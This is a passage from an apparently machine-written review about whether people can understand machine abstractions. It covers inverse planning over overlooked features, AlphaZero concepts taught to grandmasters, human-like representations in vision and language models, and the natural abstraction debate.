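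The timing of the cue can matter. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes a 1972 study by Bransford and Johnson, in which people read paragraphs too abstract to follow without a title such as "Washing Laundry". Those who saw the title first understood and remembered more than those who saw it afterwards. A late explanation may help more if people can go back to what puzzled them, as they could with a machine's stored representation.

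### One purpose, two interpretations

Knowing the purpose isn't always enough to know what someone else has in mind. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old. The system produces bright colours and cartoons, whereas the person had imagined bold shapes and very little text. Both versions serve the purpose but emphasise different features.

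Subramonyam and colleagues call each side's interpretation a *frame*. It includes the attributes that matter for the task, their preferred values, the relations and constraints between them, and their priorities. If the system displayed its frame, the person could see that the frame covered colour and imagery but not the amount of text. Otherwise, they might ask for something "less childish" and lose the parts they liked.

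The framework draws on theories of cognition and an analysis of existing interfaces, and its examples illustrate the idea but don't test it. Subramonyam and colleagues also don't assume that the frame a system displays matches its internal state, so a person could understand the displayed frame perfectly and still be wrong about how the system represents the task.

### Working out what someone overlooked

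An observer often has to infer an unstated purpose from behaviour. In machine learning, the usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward that would make the observed behaviour a good plan. It normally assumes that the person plans with a complete and accurate picture of the task. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane without realizing it. An observer who assumes they know about the lane may conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

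To avoid such mistakes, an observer can infer the reward $R$ and the person's simplified transition function $\tilde{T}$ together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

Here $\zeta$ is the observed sequence of states and actions. The first term on the right is the probability that someone with this reward and this model of the task would behave that way, and the second is the prior probability of that reward and model together. Standard inverse reinforcement learning varies $R$ but always uses the true transition function.

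Rane and colleagues applied both methods to mazes with notched blocks, like those that Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used to study fixation. Each maze has a pink goal and a yellow one. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but treats the blocks as solid. It can reach pink without using a notch only in the first of the three mazes, so it goes to pink there and to yellow in the other two.

As an invented example, suppose that walkers who think they can reach both goals choose the one they prefer 95% of the time, and that walkers who think they can reach only the yellow goal always go there.

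| Walker | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in maze 2 | Yellow in maze 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that everyone notices the notches compares only the first and third rows, and concludes with 95% confidence that the walker prefers yellow. An observer who considers all four rows, starting with equal odds on each, concludes with 91% confidence that the walker prefers pink. The second observer also infers that the walker probably overlooked the notches.

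Rane and colleagues' programs showed the same pattern. In the hardest case, the program that inferred only the reward gave a wrong answer with high confidence, while the one that also accounted for what the walker had noticed gave the right answer. The researchers then showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred pink and whether the walker had realized they could walk through notches. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of people correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 70% in the hardest case.

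Most people can infer the simplification behind a choice, at least when they know what to look for. Participants had read in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and would always pick their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible. Even with this help, 30% mistook the walker's oversight for a preference.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a learner can do on the real task if it ignores the person's construal:

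$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \max_{s,a} \big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\rVert_1.$$

$|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the largest total difference between the real probabilities of the next state and the ones the person planned with. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when it is 0.99. This is a worst case, but it means a small oversight can badly mislead an observer when a task has consequences far into the future.

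### Inferring what a driver tends to ignore

Banerjee and colleagues start from the other end. They assume that the observer knows what a driver wants, and try to infer which kinds of object the driver habitually notices or ignores. They call this *attention-aware inverse planning*. In their driving game, it works as follows:

1. For every possible construal $C$, such as one that includes the parked cars but not the ice, the observer works out the best plan for a driver who has only those objects in mind.
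2. The observer guesses a set of biases $\lambda$, with a separate weight for ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Together with the value of representation, these weights determine how likely the driver is to form each construal.
3. For each construal, the observer calculates how likely its plan is to produce the actions that the driver took.
4. The observer multiplies this by the probability of the construal and adds up the results for all construals.
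5. The observer adjusts the biases until the total is as high as possible.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C \Big[\prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\, \pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1),$$

where the product runs over the driver's actions $a_t$ in states $s_t$, and $\pi_\lambda(C \mid s_1)$ is the probability that a driver with biases $\lambda$ forms construal $C$ at the start. The observer never has to decide which construal the driver had in mind on a particular trip.

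This differs from inferring rewards alone in how it explains odd behaviour. If a driver keeps crossing ice, inverse reinforcement learning can explain this as a liking for ice. To test whether such an explanation could work, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate bias against thinking about ice. They then fitted a model that was given the ordinary rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor.

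The fitted model was much more erratic than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver crossed two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often, but the model mostly crossed only the first. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scene because it exposes the problem, and a more elaborate reward might have fitted better. The example still shows that an observer who explains every oddity by purpose can attribute a strange purpose to a driver and also get the driving wrong.

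They next tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers whose biases they had set, giving each type of object a weight between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips by each driver. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well but recovered those about parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car is far worse than hitting a cone, which loses only 10 points, so a driver will usually think about a parked car that is in the way, whatever the bias. If the car is not in the way, ignoring it changes nothing. In both cases the bias has little effect on what the driver does, so an observer has little evidence from which to infer it.

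The last test used ten scenes from recordings of real traffic by the self-driving company Waymo, including merges and lane changes in which overlooking a vehicle could cause a crash. A trained program drove one car while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Banerjee and colleagues gave the program a construal by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. In one highway scene, the program drove almost normally when shown only the car ahead that it had to pass, but when shown only a car behind, it headed straight for its goal and crashed.

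Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases about where other vehicles were, which way they were heading and whether they were approaching. The researchers reliably recovered each driver's biases from 80 short trips, or about 12 minutes of driving.

But all the drivers were simulated, and they formed their construals by the rules that the method assumes. The tests show that the calculation works when those rules are right, but they don't yet show that it works for people. The drivers also kept one construal for the whole trip, while people may revise theirs, and the observer was given the correct reward and the right types of bias to look for. Rane and colleagues inferred rewards and biases together in their much simpler mazes, but Banerjee and colleagues leave that to later work.

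### When the parts are unfamiliar

The observers in all these studies could recognize the parts of the representation they were trying to understand. Barsalou's students knew what Mexico and Wyoming were. The other observers had a list of what someone might overlook, such as notches or ice. The construals in Ho and colleagues' model also have familiar parts.

In the maze example, an observer who doesn't know that people can overlook notches has only the first and third rows of the table on their list, and will misjudge the walker's preference however carefully they reason. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features than their mazes, and that a fixed list like theirs would clearly not be enough.

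Barsalou's account of how people form new concepts suggests why others can usually understand those concepts. People often start with an existing concept and add or remove a property, as when someone furnishing an office looks for a "desk with a large surface". They can also combine properties, such as being flammable and being near a heat source. Another person who knows these properties can build the concept the same way once they hear what it is for.

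Knowing a representation's purpose would help people much less if the properties it used were new to them. A machine might group situations by a combination of measurements that nobody has a word for. If people were told that the combination helps to win a game, they would know why the machine uses it, but not which situations belong to the group. That abstraction would be alien in the second sense, learnable only with long effort. The honeybee's dance is similar, because its purpose is much easier to explain than its code.

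These studies can't establish whether any representation is completely alien to people, because they used only categories and omissions that the researchers could already describe. The purposes in the studies were also easy to imagine, such as staying alive or reaching a coloured square. People might have more trouble with a purpose unlike anything they have ever wanted, though an odd purpose can still be simple to state, such as wanting white squares around the edge of a grid.

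Premise 3 therefore holds provided that people know or can guess a representation's purpose and are familiar with its parts. A difference in purpose doesn't by itself violate either condition, but it could matter indirectly if it led a machine to learn to pick out different parts. Chess provides a way to separate the effect of a different purpose from the effect of unfamiliar parts, because players who try to learn a chess program's concepts already share its purpose of winning.

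## What makes a machine's abstractions differ from people's?

If step 5 is right, people should be able to follow the abstractions of a machine that shares their purpose. AlphaZero allows a fairly direct test, because it plays chess to win, as people do, but learned only from games against itself.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught player

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the program's network for concepts that chess players already use, such as king safety or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network to predict the concept's value, then tested it on new positions. If its predictions are much better than those made from the raw board or from an untrained network, training must have made the concept easier to extract.

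Many concepts passed this test. The piece values that best explained AlphaZero's evaluations were also close to the ones people usually use. But a successful prediction does not prove that the program uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues could predict one concept, which chess programmers call imbalance, from the early layers, but it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation of a position.

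When McGrath and colleagues instead broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. So although the program had a familiar purpose, it had learned some concepts that people recognize and some that nobody could yet identify.

Even copies of AlphaZero can learn to prefer different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times, changing only the random starting point. In one famous opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. The networks could differ in this way and still share the same underlying concepts, but the result shows that there can be several ways to achieve the same goal, and that chance may decide which one a machine learns.

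### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went after the unfamiliar concepts. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activity, meaning a list of weights $v$ that gives each position a score. Their method has four stages:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve advanced ideas.
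2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a concept that could explain the preference.
3. They tested whether the concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the right moves in positions that illustrated the concept, trained on some of these positions and then tried others.
4. They tested whether the concept was new to people, by checking that they could rebuild $v$ more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games.

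In its simplest form, the second stage solves

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of a worse line. The concept must score at least as high on the preferred line as on the worse one at every step. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours concepts that use few of the network's activations. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

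The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

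| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty, and the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. Schut and colleagues did run that comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

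One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then put it on the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness made it possible for White, several moves later, to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they seldom combine them this way. One grandmaster called part of another plan for the same concept "not natural".

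The parts of this concept were therefore familiar, as with an ad hoc category, and the players already knew its purpose. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. People could partly learn to use the concept without being able to define it. It seems foreign in the second of the three senses, learnable only with effort, although an afternoon of puzzles takes far less effort than decoding the honeybee's dance.

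This is evidence against step 5, because people found some of the program's abstractions hard to follow even though it largely shared their purpose. But the purposes were not identical. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people play competitively and may exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. Another explanation they suggest is that people's habits affect which ideas they consider. For example, players learn early not to give up a queen for less valuable pieces, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the values of pieces.

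The experiment can't show how far AlphaZero's abstractions differ from people's. The method finds only concepts represented as a single direction in AlphaZero's activations, and the grandmasters saw only those that another network had been able to learn from examples. These restrictions would probably have excluded any much stranger concepts.

### The same tasks with pictures or symbols

A machine's abstractions may also differ from people's because the machine receives different information. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 43 memory tasks, such as deciding whether two objects shown one after the other belong to the same category or appeared in the same place. Some networks received photograph-like scenes containing an object, while others received a list of symbols and numbers for the object's category, identity, position, rotation and size. Twenty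 people did each of 12 of the tasks.

Bai and colleagues measured the correlation between which trials were hard for the networks and which were hard for people. The correlation was 0.199 higher on average for networks that received pictures, and this advantage appeared with all five network designs and in all 18 task conditions. The researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so the advantage did not arise from one group being better at the tasks.

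They then took a network trained on symbols, froze the component that carries information from one picture to the next, and retrained only the connections into and out of that component on pictures. This hybrid matched people about as well as a network trained on pictures from the start (0.446 against 0.452). The reverse exchange hardly helped, as a component trained on pictures scored only 0.138 when it received symbols, compared with 0.126 for an untrained one.

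The likely reason is that symbolic codes remove the resemblances that lead people to make mistakes, while pictures preserve them. Two cars that look alike have codes just as far apart as two cars that look nothing alike, so a network that receives only the codes should be no more likely to confuse the first pair.

However, the picture networks relied on a component already trained on a large collection of images. When Bai and colleagues replaced it with an untrained one, the networks barely learned the tasks. The advantage may therefore come from the earlier training data as well as from the pictures. The study measured whether networks make the same mistakes as people, but a person might still understand a network that makes different ones. Still, the study shows that networks given the same tasks can differ in how closely they resemble people, for reasons unrelated to purpose.

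### What makes language models more like people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 language models that differed in many ways at once. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two things, such as a lion or a banjo, was more similar to a third. They used the answers to map 128 concepts, placing similar ones close together, and compared this map with one based on people's judgements.

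Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, best predicted a close match to people. Wider internal layers and the ability to handle longer texts also predicted a closer match. Larger models matched people better on average, but size added no predictive power once the analysis included the other factors. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, although few of the models were trained this way.

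Instruction tuning changes both what a model learns to do and the examples it learns from, so its effect could come from either. Or it may just make models better at answering the researchers' questions. A model that often misreads the question will produce a poor map even if it represents lions and banjos much as people do. Because Studdiford and colleagues compared existing models instead of training new ones, some unmeasured difference between the models could also explain part of the result.

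A few model families had published versions from several stages of training. In these, training on example answers and on preferences between answers brought the maps closer to people's. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had a smaller effect. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that training on reward moves a model's everyday concepts far from people's.

More capable models are not reliably more human-like either. Some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower scores on standard tests. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, enlarging one type of network made it more accurate but no more like people, and enlarging another made it less like them.

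### Changing the objective and nothing else

These comparisons show that purpose is not the only cause of difference. Researchers can test whether it is a cause at all by training the same network on the same data for different objectives. Mehta and Bonner (2026) did this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, using networks that sort images into classes. The usual task has 1,000 classes, and they created easier ones with between 2 and 64.

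They made the broad classes from an existing network's representations of the images. They found the direction in which the representations varied most and split the images at the midpoint, which gave two classes. Each further direction doubled the number, so three splits gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch, keeping the design, images and training settings the same.

The objective changed how the networks organized the images. A network trained on a few broad classes did not simply learn a less detailed version of what a network trained on 1,000 classes learned. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-class representation to its main directions, it did not come to resemble brain activity in the way that the broad-class representation did.

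The change also made the networks' similarity judgements more like people's. Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with 4.7 million judgements in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched these judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, and one of the broad-class networks matched them best of all the models tested, including well-known models trained on far more data. Training a network to reproduce the 1,000 classes, which are categories that people named, therefore did not produce the most human-like similarity judgements.

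The choice of classes mattered too. Training a network on classes based on brightness and other simple pixel properties produced representations that matched the brain less well than an untrained network's did. Training made little difference to the match with brain areas that handle the earliest stages of vision, probably because the network's design already determines much of what its early layers respond to.

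This is good evidence that changing the objective alone can change a representation. But sorting images is very different from pursuing a goal in the world, and people can easily understand both objectives. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than step 5: a different objective can produce a different abstraction, which may be either more or less like a person's.

Comparisons of existing models give mixed results on how much the training objective matters. *MOSAIC* (2026) examined models that analyse images of diseased tissue. Sharing a training objective raised the similarity between two models by 0.076 on average, while sharing a family of network designs raised it by 0.051. The two effects were sometimes hard to separate, because one model shared neither its objective nor its design with any other.

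In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. The models' objectives did not explain which dimensions were widely shared, and neither did their design, training data, size or performance. This result doesn't contradict *MOSAIC*, because two models with the same objective can resemble each other without sharing more with models in general.

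Mahner and colleagues also asked people what the 64 highest-scoring images on a dimension had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions least shared across models, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. The rarely shared dimensions were no less important to the models that had them. Nearly every kind of vision model may therefore contain both abstractions that people recognize and ones that they don't.

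Like Barsalou's students who weren't given a story, the people in this study weren't told what each dimension was for, so some of the puzzling dimensions might make sense with an explanation. But a model's objective didn't explain which dimensions were unusual, so telling people the objective would probably not be enough.

A mathematical result also suggests that objectives matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two learners with different objectives can disagree about the relative distances between things, however much data they receive, and that giving them the same objective removes this obstacle. The result applies to a strict standard of agreement, since two learners might disagree about exact distances and still agree that a lion is more like a tiger than like a banjo.

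### Why an agent with many goals can leave out less

How many goals an agent has may matter as much as what they are, because each new goal can make another distinction necessary. The program that only had to leave a building could merge rooms A and B, but it would have to tell them apart if somebody might also ask it to go to the kitchen.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this claim. They consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate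 $\hat P$ of the real transition probabilities $P$, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on a kind of bet. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the gate at the level crossing is down, and gives the agent a choice of two goals. It can turn left and then find the gate down on at most $k$ of its next 100 visits, or turn right and then find it down on more than $k$. A capable agent will choose the likelier goal. If the gate is down 30% of the time, the agent will turn right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large, switching somewhere near 30. The observer can therefore estimate the probability by varying $k$ and watching only the agent's first turn.

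With a probability of 0.3 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and 2 points for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate information about its surroundings, even if no one trained it to predict them.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this doesn't apply to an agent whose goals all concern only the next moment. Such an agent can behave perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The combination of many goals and long plans prevents an agent from dropping details.

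The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change. It also assumes that the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough. In an experiment by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

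Even a general agent can ignore some things. The estimate can be far off in relative terms for rare events, so the agent need not know whether something happens once in a thousand trips or once in ten thousand. More importantly for whether a machine's abstractions are foreign to people, the theorem concerns what information an agent must have, not the form it takes. Two agents could have equally accurate information about a town but divide the town up so differently that one would find the other's representation very hard to follow.

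Some of the gap between people and machines may instead come from the number of goals each pursues. People have many goals, so they need broad knowledge of a place even if they think about only a small part of it on any one trip. A program trained on a single reward doesn't need that knowledge. Even if its goal is familiar, such as getting out of a building, its abstractions may lack distinctions that people take for granted because they also cook and read.

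### Does the world favour certain abstractions?

Researchers disagree about how far different learners will end up with the same abstractions. The LessWrong post that proposed the game with black and white squares argues that any agreement comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. Its best argument is that, for any abstraction, it is possible to design a system that lacks it by changing the system's senses, limits or utility function. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera would have no use for the concept of blue, even if it had the same goals as one with a colour camera. If learners must be alike in all these respects before they agree, their agreement reveals little about the world.

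John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself contains summaries that a wide variety of learners will find useful. Temperature, for example, makes it possible to predict much of what a gas will do without following each molecule. The best argument for the hypothesis is that a system that ignored such summaries might need exponentially more computing or data to do equally well. Even a system whose goal concerned only the positions of particular atoms would therefore need ordinary concepts to achieve it.

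Defenders of the hypothesis also have an answer to the game of squares. If both programs played on the same board, each would have to predict what the other would do, so the program whose goal involved the top and bottom halves would also need the concepts of rim and middle. This is close to the point about breadth. The original programs could keep their abstractions separate because nothing else in their world was relevant to their goals.

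A third proposal, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), compares abstractions to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast. The similarity depends on shared conditions, including a backbone, and squid, which lack one, look quite different. Likewise, learners with similar data and pressures, such as the need to save memory, should arrive at similar abstractions, but the agreement may disappear when conditions change.

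The post's best evidence comes from programs that classify images. They label ordinary pictures as people do, but a change that people can barely see may make a program classify an apple as a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would label it a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. The data had been enough for classifiers to match people on ordinary pictures, but deeper agreement also required changing how the classifier worked.

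Widely shared abstractions would be expected on either Wentworth's view or the convergent one, so finding them doesn't show which is right. Much of the evidence also comes from models trained on human material. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that these models are converging on the human-scale world as people's instruments and theories present it, rather than on reality itself. How far models converge is also uncertain. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers there re-examined an influential claim that models grow more alike as they become more capable, and found a more complicated picture once they asked what the similarity scores meant. Mahner and colleagues cite work showing that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size.

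AlphaZero learned chess without human data, so its rediscovery of king safety and the value of a queen is some of the best evidence that a shared world can produce shared concepts. But it has the same goal as human players, and the world of chess is very small. To test the three positions against each other, researchers would need a learner with broad abilities, no human data and goals unlike people's. If it still had concepts such as temperature or solid object, that would support Wentworth's view most. If its concepts changed whenever researchers altered its senses or goals, that would most support the view behind the game of squares.
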